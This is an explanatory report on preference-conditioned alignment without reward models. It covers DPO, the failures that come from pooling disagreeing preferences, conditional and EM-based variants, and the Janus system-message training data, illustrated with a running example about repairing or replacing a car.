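# Serving Many User Preferences with One Language Model, Without a Reward Model

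## What does it mean to align one model to many preferences without a reward model?

Aligning a language model means training it to go beyond continuing text and act as an assistant whose answers people approve of. Developers usually ask people to choose between answers, then train the model toward the answers that people in general prefer, so it responds to everyone in the same way. Newer methods keep the single model but pair each request with an explicit preference for it to follow. Some of these methods also do without the reward model, a separate network that the usual training relies on to score answers.

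Suppose two people type the same request: "My car is fourteen years old and needs a new gearbox. Should I repair it or replace it?" Marta wants a two-sentence verdict based on cost alone (answer A). Joel wants a long discussion that weighs emissions against money (answer B). Both answers are competent, but a model that gives everyone the same one will disappoint either Marta or Joel.

### From choices to rewards

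Researchers treat the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ given a prompt $x$. Training on preferences changes these probabilities. The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt and a record of which was preferred. Marta's choice of A over B makes one preference pair, and Joel's choice of B over A makes another.

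The standard way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it in three phases:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers.
2. They sample pairs of responses from that model, have people choose between them, and train a reward model to give each response a score that predicts the choices.
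3. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable.

A penalty in the last phase keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is the model from the first phase. The penalty is needed because the reward model's scores are accurate only for text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

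People supply choices and the reward model has to supply scores, so the second phase needs a formula that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. Training the reward model means choosing the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

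### How DPO drops the separate model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Its derivation starts from the goal of the third RLHF phase, which is to maximize expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. That problem has a known exact solution:

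$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) interprets this kind of alignment as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence that updates it.

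The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But one can solve it for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the DPO loss is

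$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

- The first log-ratio measures how much more probable the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, makes the preferred response than the reference model did. The second does the same for the rejected response.
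- $\beta$ sets how much a shift in probability counts for. With a small $\beta$ the policy must move a long way from the reference model to express a firm preference.
- The sigmoid turns the scaled difference into the probability of the choice that the person in fact made.
- The negative logarithm is a penalty that shrinks toward zero as that probability nears one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the dataset.

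At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the predicted probability of Marta's choice is 50%. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the difference between the log-ratios becomes $\log 4$, about 1.39. With $\beta = 1$, the predicted probability of her choice rises to 80%; with $\beta = 0.1$, it rises only to about 53%, and training continues to widen the difference. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

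Their tests used models of up to 6 billion parameters. For summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 was the judge model (a language model that compares responses in place of people). It preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. By 2026 DPO had become a standard method. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as a "reward-model-free alternative" to RLHF.

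DPO removes the separate reward network, but it still defines a reward, $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which anyone with both models can compute for any response. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it can represent every reward function compatible with Bradley-Terry, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and so does not affect preferences between responses. DPO therefore still assumes that a single numerical score underlies people's choices.

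The implicit reward seems rather weak at scoring other models' text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines a gap in accuracy between implicit and explicit reward models on new data. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 55.38, while an explicit reward model built on the same base averaged 67.99. The two models came from different developers, so their training data may explain some of the difference. A model whose implicit reward scores text poorly may still write well. When Rafailov and colleagues moved their summarizers from forum posts to news articles, DPO still did better than PPO.

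### Telling the model whose preference to serve

Nothing in the standard DPO loss records who made a choice. Marta's pair and Joel's pair enter with the same prompt and opposite labels, and the two pull against each other. A preference-conditioned model gets one more input, the condition $c$, which carries the preference to serve. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, write the implicit reward accordingly:

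$$\hat r_\theta(c,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid c, x)}$$

The rest of the loss keeps the same form. Response A is preferred under Marta's condition and response B under Joel's, so the two records no longer contradict each other because their inputs now differ.

Conditions come in three forms. The most familiar is words. A system message, which is text placed before the user's request, can state the preference directly. The instructions used in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) already included simple examples, such as "You must generate a detailed and long answer." That instruction would suit Joel's taste for length but doesn't address his concern for emissions.

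The numbers in a preference can be weights or target scores. A weight vector gives the importance of each objective, as in the prefix "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" from *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026). A target score sets the desired level of one attribute, such as helpfulness 5 out of 5 in the work of Guo and colleagues. Marta could give cost a weight of 1 and emissions a weight of 0, or ask for a level of detail of 1 out of 5, and neither choice would determine the other.

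Users can give examples of their preferences instead of describing them. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts a few of a person's past choices into the prompt and trains the model to infer the rest. If Joel had twice picked the longer and greener of two answers, say about heating and about holidays, the model would have some reason to give him B, though two choices would also fit many other explanations.

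All three, including weight vectors, can be given to the model as text in its prompt. They differ in what the user has to know and say about their own preference, and in how much the model has to infer.

### How much of a reward model remains

A DPO-type loss specifies only how the policy learns from pairs of responses. A person or an automated method must still choose the better response in each pair, and methods that claim to avoid reward models differ considerably in how this choice is made.

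At the strict end there is no learned scorer anywhere in training. The DPO experiments on summaries and dialogue qualify, because people made the choices and the policy learned from those choices alone. (GPT-4 came in afterwards, to evaluate the results.)

Many methods use a scorer only to label the data before training. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on film reviews, a sentiment classifier picked the more positive of two continuations. Guo and colleagues used helpfulness and honesty scores that GPT-4 had assigned, and Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million synthetic preferences. No reward model runs while the policy trains, but the policy still learns the scorer's preferences, including its mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A dataset labelled with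 that bias would serve Marta badly even if no later step used a reward model.

Other methods still use reward models during training, including some described as DPO methods. In each round of *OPTune* (2024), the policy generates new responses, a reward model scores them, and the scores determine which pairs are used in the next DPO update. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) adds to the DPO loss a margin computed from the outputs of reward models for the other objectives. *One Model for All* (2026) trains a preference-conditioned model with PPO, using reward models to score every response the policy generates.

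*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) compares offline training, on a fixed set of pairs, with online training, in which the policy keeps producing new responses for scoring. Online training did significantly better when the reward model or verifier that had labelled the data was still available. When plenty of human labelling is available instead, the paper recommends repeated offline rounds with newly collected pairs. Doing without a reward model removes a component and its errors, but it also removes an easy way to judge the policy's new responses.

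### Following one view, covering many, or matching a population

"Serving many preferences" is itself ambiguous. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims, and the gearbox question separates them well:

- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. Marta and Joel would both receive the case for repairing, the case for replacing and perhaps the case for giving up the car.
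- Steerable pluralism means responding faithfully to a specified perspective or preference. Marta would receive her short verdict on cost, and Joel his long discussion.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as some population does. If 60% of drivers would repair the car, the model would recommend repair about 60% of the time.

The rest of this report is about steerable pluralism, the goal of preference-conditioned models. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if, given a query $x$ and an attribute $a$ from a chosen set, its response faithfully reflects $a$.

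*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, uses these three aims as the first layer of a two-layer taxonomy. The second layer is the human reference, the people whose judgements define success: an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup. This layer matters because averages can hide errors. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour repair, a model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall average of 50% but misrepresents both groups.

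For steerable pluralism the survey's central warning is that a change in the output does not establish that the model followed the condition faithfully. When the condition names a group $g$, Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

where $P_0$ is the model's distribution of answers without the condition, $P_{s=g}$ its distribution with the condition, $P_H^g$ the answers of actual members of the group, and $D$ a distance between distributions. Say that 70% of rural drivers would repair the car, that the model recommends repair 40% of the time by default, and that it does so 95% of the time when told that the user is a rural driver. The condition has moved the output by 55 percentage points, yet the gap to real rural drivers has shrunk only from 30 points to 25. The first 30 points of the movement brought the model level with them, and the other 25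 carried it past them into caricature.

This test needs human answers for comparison, and many conditions have none. A weight vector of 80% harmless and 20% helpful does not describe any population, and Wu and Bodhwani stress that a synthetic persona is no substitute for a sampled respondent. Only 29 of the 70 works they examined state both a pluralistic aim and an empirically grounded human reference.

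Serving one person, such as Marta, also differs from serving a population, and researchers disagree about whether to call it pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as steerable pluralism because the model is steered to one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani separate the two. In their terms, personalization succeeds if the answer suits a particular individual, whereas pluralistic alignment concerns how a model represents or preserves the preferences of many people. A model could predict Marta's choices perfectly and still leave out views that are common among other drivers, or it could reproduce the national split on old cars to the percentage point and still give Marta an answer she can't use. The training methods overlap so much that the same technique can be used for either purpose, but each needs its own evidence,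 since a test on Marta's choices does not show how well the model represents other people's preferences.

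## Why does training on pooled preferences fail people who disagree?

A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers, but not how strongly. So when a dataset combines choices from people who want different things, a large group with a mild preference can outweigh a small group with a strong one.

Suppose that 70% of the people who ask the gearbox question are like Marta and 30% are like Joel. Marta's group prefers the short verdict, A, by a reward gap of 1. Joel's group prefers the long discussion, B, by a gap of 5. Assume also that both groups' rewards are on one scale, so that averaging them makes sense. The average gap between A and B is then

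$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-5) = -0.8$$

so B is better on average. The choices point the other way. Under Bradley-Terry, people in Marta's group choose A 73.1% of the time and people in Joel's group choose it 0.7% of the time. In the pooled data, the share of comparisons that A wins is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-5) \approx 0.512 + 0.002 = 0.514$$

Standard DPO fits a single implicit reward to all of these choices. A reward gap of about 0.055 in favor of A predicts the 51.4% rate. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives A and B equally often, dividing that gap by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives odds of $e^{0.55} \approx 1.73$ to 1 for A. Everyone, including Joel, therefore gets A about 63% of the time. A policy that maximized the true average reward with the same $\beta$ would give B 99.97% of the time.

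Stronger feelings would barely help Joel's group. If their gap were 50 instead of 5, A's share of the choices would fall only from 51.4% to 51.2%, because 30% of the people can supply at most 30% of the choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example with higher stakes. Most of a college-advice chatbot's customers are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on customer feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This spares most users a small inconvenience but deprives poorer users of information they need to afford college.

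### Pooled comparisons recover a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the model does not receive as input. In the gearbox data, the hidden context is the group each person belongs to. They prove that fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to such data ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician:

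$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\,p(y \succ y')\,\big]$$

This is the share of choices that a response wins, averaged over the alternatives $y'$ in the dataset. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for each response must equal the rate in the data:

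$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\,\big]$$

The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count also has a higher fitted reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted reward for every response, so a real network will follow the rule only roughly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to DPO, showing that the ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}} / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ ranks responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

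Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda order matches the order of average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent between responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each response. Ordinary noise can meet these conditions, but the deviations of a minority with its own consistent taste don't.

More strangely, Borda count's ranking of two responses can depend on a third. For example, the gearbox data could include another answer, C, which recommends selling the car and cycling. Joel's group rates C halfway between A and B, while Marta's group rates it 5 below B. If the dataset compares all three equally often, A wins 62% of its comparisons with the other two and B wins 73%, so B now ranks first even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

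Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards they estimated from each group's answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The true average reward doesn't depend on sampling, so collecting more data in the same proportions can't fix this.

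One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a four-point scale. With equal sampling, Borda count put the third option first, although Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked it only second or third. Average reward favoured the fourth, "not at all likely". Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours options that are widely acceptable over those with deep support, and note the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers.

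When several people label the same pair, many developers also keep only the majority's choice for training. With enough labellers per pair, A's 51.4% would become a unanimous win, and the policy would give Joel's answer less than 37% of the time.

### What is the best single policy, and can anyone learn it?

If everybody must share one policy, someone has to decide how to combine their rewards. Shirali and colleagues impose the modest requirement that the combined ranking not depend on features of the rewards that choices can't reveal. They prove that, under weak assumptions, any rule that meets this requirement must be a weighted sum of people's rewards for a response, plus a constant. Weighting everyone equally gives the average reward, which they adopt as the natural target.

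This rules out the popular max-min rule, which picks the answer with the highest reward for whoever is worst off. Suppose Marta's group assigns rewards of 1 to A and 0 to B, and Joel's group assigns 0 to A and 5 to B. The worst-off group gets 0 either way, so the two answers tie. Adding 10 to both of Joel's group's rewards makes the rule pick A, while adding 10 to both of Marta's group's rewards instead makes it pick B. Neither addition changes the difference between a group's two rewards, so neither would change anyone's choices.

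Average reward passes this test, but it can't be determined from anonymous choices. A population in which everybody prefers A by 0.055 would choose A 51.4% of the time, just as the gearbox users do. The best answer is A for that population and B for the gearbox users, but no number of anonymous comparisons between A and B could distinguish the two groups. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any continuous model of choice.

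*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average utility training on pooled preferences can lose in the worst case. With DPO and RLHF, the loss can grow exponentially as people's choices become more sharply determined by their utilities, or even be unbounded, depending on which pairs the dataset contains. Nash learning from human feedback, which optimizes a policy against pairwise preferences instead of a single reward, achieves the best possible guarantee, but its loss can still grow in proportion to the same sharpness.

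Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that asking the same person twice is enough to distinguish a divided population from an indecisive one. Two random gearbox users disagree about A and B 50% of the time, but one user asked twice gives different answers only 28% of the time. In the population of near-indifferent people, both figures would be about 50%. The result holds only if a person's two answers are independent given their preference, which is doubtful if people remember what they said. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data.

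Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much the reward gap varies between people, $V$, and add it to DPO's predicted choice rate:

$$p(y_2 \succ y_1) \approx \sigma(h) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

Here $h$ is the policy's implicit reward gap and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In the gearbox example, standard DPO rejects the best policy because a gap of $-0.8$ implies that people choose A only 31% of the time, when the true rate is 51%. With the theoretical value $\alpha = 1$ and the paper's estimate of $V$, the prediction rises to 41%, halfway to the true rate. In the paper's simulations, values of $\alpha$ above 1 worked better.

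DPO can reach the right answer with much more information. Suppose representatives of every type of user label every pair, the types are equally common, and training keeps only the pairs on which all the representatives agree. Take ten gearbox labellers, seven like Marta and three like Joel. If all ten agree, the odds that they prefer B to A are $e^{15-7} = e^8$ to 1. The exponent is ten times the average gap of 0.8, so a rescaled DPO loss on the unanimous pairs recovers the average-reward policy. Shirali and colleagues call this property consistency, meaning that training converges on the best policy given enough data.

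This approach discards most of the data, because those ten labellers would all agree only about once in 10,000 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types and Bradley-Terry choices, no consistent loss of this direct kind can use the pairs on which people disagree. They instead train a reward model for each type, average the scores, relabel the data and then run DPO. This uses all the data but requires the reward models that the direct approach was meant to avoid.

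Another experiment fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on choices from three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. DPO on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 67.4% of test cases, and the unanimous-only loss raised this to 71.7%. The experiment resampled the simulated labels until all three types agreed, so it didn't lose training data by discarding pairs. A reward model trained on the anonymous labels scored 89.6%, so in this test, replacing DPO's implicit reward with an explicit one helped far more than correcting for disagreement.

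### Response times as a measure of strength

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose using information that is easier to collect, namely how long each person took to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates randomly until it reaches one of two boundaries, $+b$ for one answer or $-b$ for the other. The evidence drifts at a rate $v$, the difference in utility between the answers, so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster. The probability of choosing the first answer is $\sigma(2bv)$, which has the Bradley-Terry form.

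With $b = 0.5$, the model reproduces the choice rates in the gearbox example and predicts an average decision time of 0.23 units for Marta's group and 0.10 for Joel's. If everyone were nearly indifferent, the average would be 0.25. Average decision time therefore distinguishes the two populations, which anonymous choices could not separate.

The estimator doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. Write $z_i = 1$ if person $i$ chose A and $-1$ if they chose B, and let $t_i$ be their response time. The estimate of the average preference is

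$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

where the weight $w_b$ is large for very quick choices and close to zero for very slow ones. Echenique and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any mixture of preferences, even when each person makes only one choice. They also show how to estimate $b$ from the response times themselves.

In simulations, the error of the choice-only method stopped falling as the data grew, while the new estimator's error kept falling. On 13,793 choices by real people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later, both methods closely matched the participants' average preference. The cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without.

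Language models would be a harder test. People comparing two long answers spend much of their time reading, and although the paper discusses a correction for time unrelated to the decision, its experiments involve only small sums of money and delays. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary $b$. If Joel decides more carefully than Marta, his choices will be more consistent even if he doesn't care more, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from choices alone. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, and nobody has yet built the estimator into a full alignment method. Even if the estimator worked perfectly, it would only identify the best compromise, which in the gearbox example gives Marta's group the wrong answer almost every time.

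### Adding the condition to the loss

A preference-conditioned model doesn't have to compromise. Its loss follows from the same derivation as standard DPO, except that the reward is now $r(c,x,y)$, the reward of response $y$ for people whose condition is $c$. The term that has to cancel becomes $\beta \log Z(c,x)$, and it still does, because both responses in a preference pair share the same condition as well as the same prompt. The result is the conditional DPO loss:

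$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid c,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid c,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid c,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid c,x)}\right)\right]$$

The cancellation works only within a condition. A pair whose two responses came with different conditions would leave behind two different values of $Z$.

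We can attach a condition to each gearbox choice, "short verdict, cost only" for Marta's group and "long discussion, weigh emissions" for Joel's. Under the first condition, A wins 73.1% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A are then $e^{10}$ to 1, so the model gives Marta A 99.995% of the time. Under the second, A wins 0.7% of comparisons, the fitted gap is $-5$, and Joel almost always gets B. Each group reaches the optimum it would have had with its own model, and the loss doesn't have to compare Marta's rewards with Joel's.

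This assumes enough data for each condition and a network flexible enough to treat the conditions differently. If the network ignores $c$, the loss reduces to the pooled loss and the figure for everyone returns to 63%.

### When people say the same thing and want different things

The derivation also assumes that everyone with the same condition has the same rewards. If they don't, the model fits the pooled choice rate within each condition, and everything Siththaranjan and colleagues proved about hidden context applies there too.

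Suppose everyone in Marta's group and a third of Joel's group write "give me practical advice", while the rest of Joel's group asks for a long discussion of emissions. Among the people who ask for practical advice, 87.5% now prefer A by 1 and 12.5% prefer B by 5. A wins 64% of their comparisons, and the trained model gives them A 99.7% of the time.

| Training | Marta's group gets A | Joel's group gets A | Average reward lost |
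|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 63% | 63% | 1.21 |
| Best single policy | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.70 |
| Conditional DPO, shared statement | 99.7% | 99.7% for a third, about 0% for the rest | 0.50 |
| Conditional DPO, full condition | 99.995% | about 0% | about 0 |

The last column compares what people receive with always receiving their favourite answer. Even an incomplete condition beats the best single policy here. But the people it misdescribes get their preferred answer, B, only 0.3% of the time, down from 37%. A more informative condition makes the model favour the majority's answer more strongly, so people who fit the same description but prefer a different answer get theirs less often.

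Siththaranjan and colleagues give a rough indication of how much a condition can leave out. They trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each response, using a dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On the combined data, the response text explained 53% of the variation in reward. Splitting the data by labelling objective, which amounts to supplying the objective as a condition, raised this to 89% for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. With a second version of their model, the figure rose from 41% to 63% for helpfulness and 53% for harmlessness. The two versions give different estimates of how much hidden context remains after the split, but some remains in both.

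### Inferring groups when there is no condition

When a dataset contains no statements, scores or group labels, researchers can instead infer the groups from the choices. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) does this with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for data from several unknown sources. Its algorithm, EM-DPO, starts with $K$ copies of a fine-tuned model, one for each assumed type of user, and alternates between two steps.

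1. The first step estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, given their choices. If $\eta_k$ is the current share of type $k$ and $P_k$ is the probability that policy $k$'s implicit reward assigns to a choice, person $i$ belongs to type $k$ with probability

$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{i,j})}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice}_{i,j})}$$

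2. The second step trains every policy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighting person $i$'s choices by $\gamma_{i,k}$ when it trains policy $k$. It also updates the shares $\eta_k$.

Once the policies fit the gearbox groups, a person who chooses B on one such question has a 61% chance of belonging to Joel's group, and a person who makes three such choices has a 96% chance. The method therefore works best when the dataset links several choices to the same person, even if it contains no other information about them. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) uses a variational form of EM that assigns each comparison, rather than each person, to a mixture component.

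If each person makes only one choice between two answers, inferring groups can be impossible. Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, whatever those preferences are. Choices among three answers can reveal the disagreement. If half the people assign rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to three answers and the other half assign −2, 0 and 2, the middle answer is chosen only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. The researchers use a theorem from econometrics to show that one three-way choice per person is in principle enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given unlimited people, sufficiently varied responses and rewards that are linear in known features.

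The practical gains are smaller. One test used three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. For the two opposites, EM-DPO with three-way choices predicted preferences with 58% accuracy, compared with 51% to 53% for ordinary DPO and 76% and 77% for models trained with the true personality labels. For the third personality, EM-DPO was slightly less accurate than ordinary DPO (63% against 67%). In a second test, simulated users from four countries each answered 32 opinion questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

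These figures come from choosing, for each group, whichever trained policy suits it best. A deployed system would still have to work out which policy to use for a new user with no history. To avoid this choice, Chidambaram and colleagues merge the policies into one that minimizes the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group loses compared with its own best policy. Regret depends only on differences in reward, so it avoids the problem with max-min. On the country data, merging lowered the worst group's regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73, but every group again gets the same compromise policy.

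The number of groups is also a guess, people's tastes probably vary continuously, and EM can settle on different groups from different starting points. The method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) also works without annotator identities or predefined groups, but it learns a distribution over several reward functions, so it still needs reward models. If users can state what they want, even imperfectly, a condition gives the model information that these methods have to infer from choices, and it does so from a new user's first request.

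## How does a model learn to follow preferences stated in words?

Marta's preference is easy to write into a system message, but a model won't necessarily follow it. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) reports that, in early experiments, proprietary models could adapt to unfamiliar system messages and open ones could not. It gives the training data as the probable cause. Developers had usually trained open models with one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and a model can't learn to respond to differences between messages if the message never changes.

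The researchers therefore trained a model with 7 billion parameters, called Janus, on almost 200,000 different system messages, each describing what a user might value. The approach began with this model, and work published as late as 2026 still uses Janus's training data and benchmark.

### Three system messages for every request

The training data, the Multifaceted Collection, began as 1.27 million requests from five existing datasets. The Janus team removed duplicates, sampled 100,000 requests and dropped those that already contained a role or a style instruction, since these would have pulled every new preference in the same direction. This left 65,653 requests, more than a fifth of them from a single set of coding questions. The team then built the data in four steps:

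1. They wrote a small tree of preferences by hand. Its four main branches, or dimensions, are style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. These divide into 18 subdimensions, such as tone and format, and then into 107 values, such as "concise" or "step-by-step".
2. For each request, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a few of these values as examples and had it write a new set to suit the request, with one value from each dimension. They did this three times per request.
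3. GPT-4 Turbo turned each set into a system message about a paragraph long, which also gave the model a role to play.
4. GPT-4 Turbo answered the request once under each of its three system messages.

For the gearbox question, one system message might describe Marta, who knows little about cars and wants a two-sentence verdict on cost that doesn't overstate certainty about prices. A second might describe Joel, who wants a long discussion of emissions. A third might describe Nadia, a trained mechanic who wants a step-by-step diagnosis and a warning about lifting the car safely. The full dataset contains 196,956 system messages, each with its own response, and about 798,000 distinct descriptions of values.

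The hand-written tree kept the preferences relevant. When the team let GPT-4 Turbo invent preferences freely for ten requests, some were unrelated to the task, such as an interest in nutrition for a maths problem about apples, and others gave away part of the solution. Even with the tree, quality varied. A small LLaMA model rated 20,000 of the system messages and gave 69% of them at least 4 out of 5 for being relevant and specific to the request.

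### Using one reader's answer as another's mistake

Janus's main training was supervised. The team started from Mistral 7B, a pretrained model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and trained it to reproduce GPT-4 Turbo's response to the system message and request. For a second version, they added DPO, which needs preference pairs.

They made these pairs without asking anyone to compare responses. For each request, they picked one of the three system messages and labelled the response written for it as preferred. The rejected response was one GPT-4 Turbo had written for another message. Under Marta's message, for example, her verdict A is preferred and Joel's discussion B is rejected.

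In ordinary preference data, the rejected response is often worse for almost everyone, perhaps because it is vague or contains a mistake. A model can learn to avoid such responses without using the system message. Here, B is a good response for a different user, and the same model wrote both A and B. If the choice of the preferred message is arbitrary, a model that ignores the messages can predict the winner of a new pair only about half the time. To do better under the conditional DPO loss, it has to make A more probable when the message describes Marta.

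The labels can still be wrong. If two system messages for the same request ask for similar things, the rejected response may suit the first message just as well. GPT-4 Turbo may also have failed to follow the message it was given. The team built the reference answers for their benchmark in much the same way, and human annotators judged 70% of them good, while 23.7% answered the request but didn't follow the system message and 6.3% were poor. If the training data has similar faults, roughly a quarter of the responses Janus learned to imitate answered the request but missed the stated preference.

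No reward model or judge model labels these pairs, so the recipe depends less on learned scores than methods that rank responses with GPT-4 do. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferences, the messages and the responses. Janus therefore learns what GPT-4 Turbo would write for someone like Marta, and no real user with her preferences confirms that they like the responses.

### Tests on 921 new system messages

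For the benchmark, the team took 315 requests from five existing test sets and had GPT-4 Turbo write three new system messages for each. The model also wrote a reference answer for every message and four scoring rubrics, one per dimension. Removing 24 bad items left 921. The messages had new wording and new combinations of values, and their average textual overlap with the training messages was low (0.17 on ROUGE-L, where 1 means identical text). However, they came from the same model as the training messages and followed the same four dimensions.

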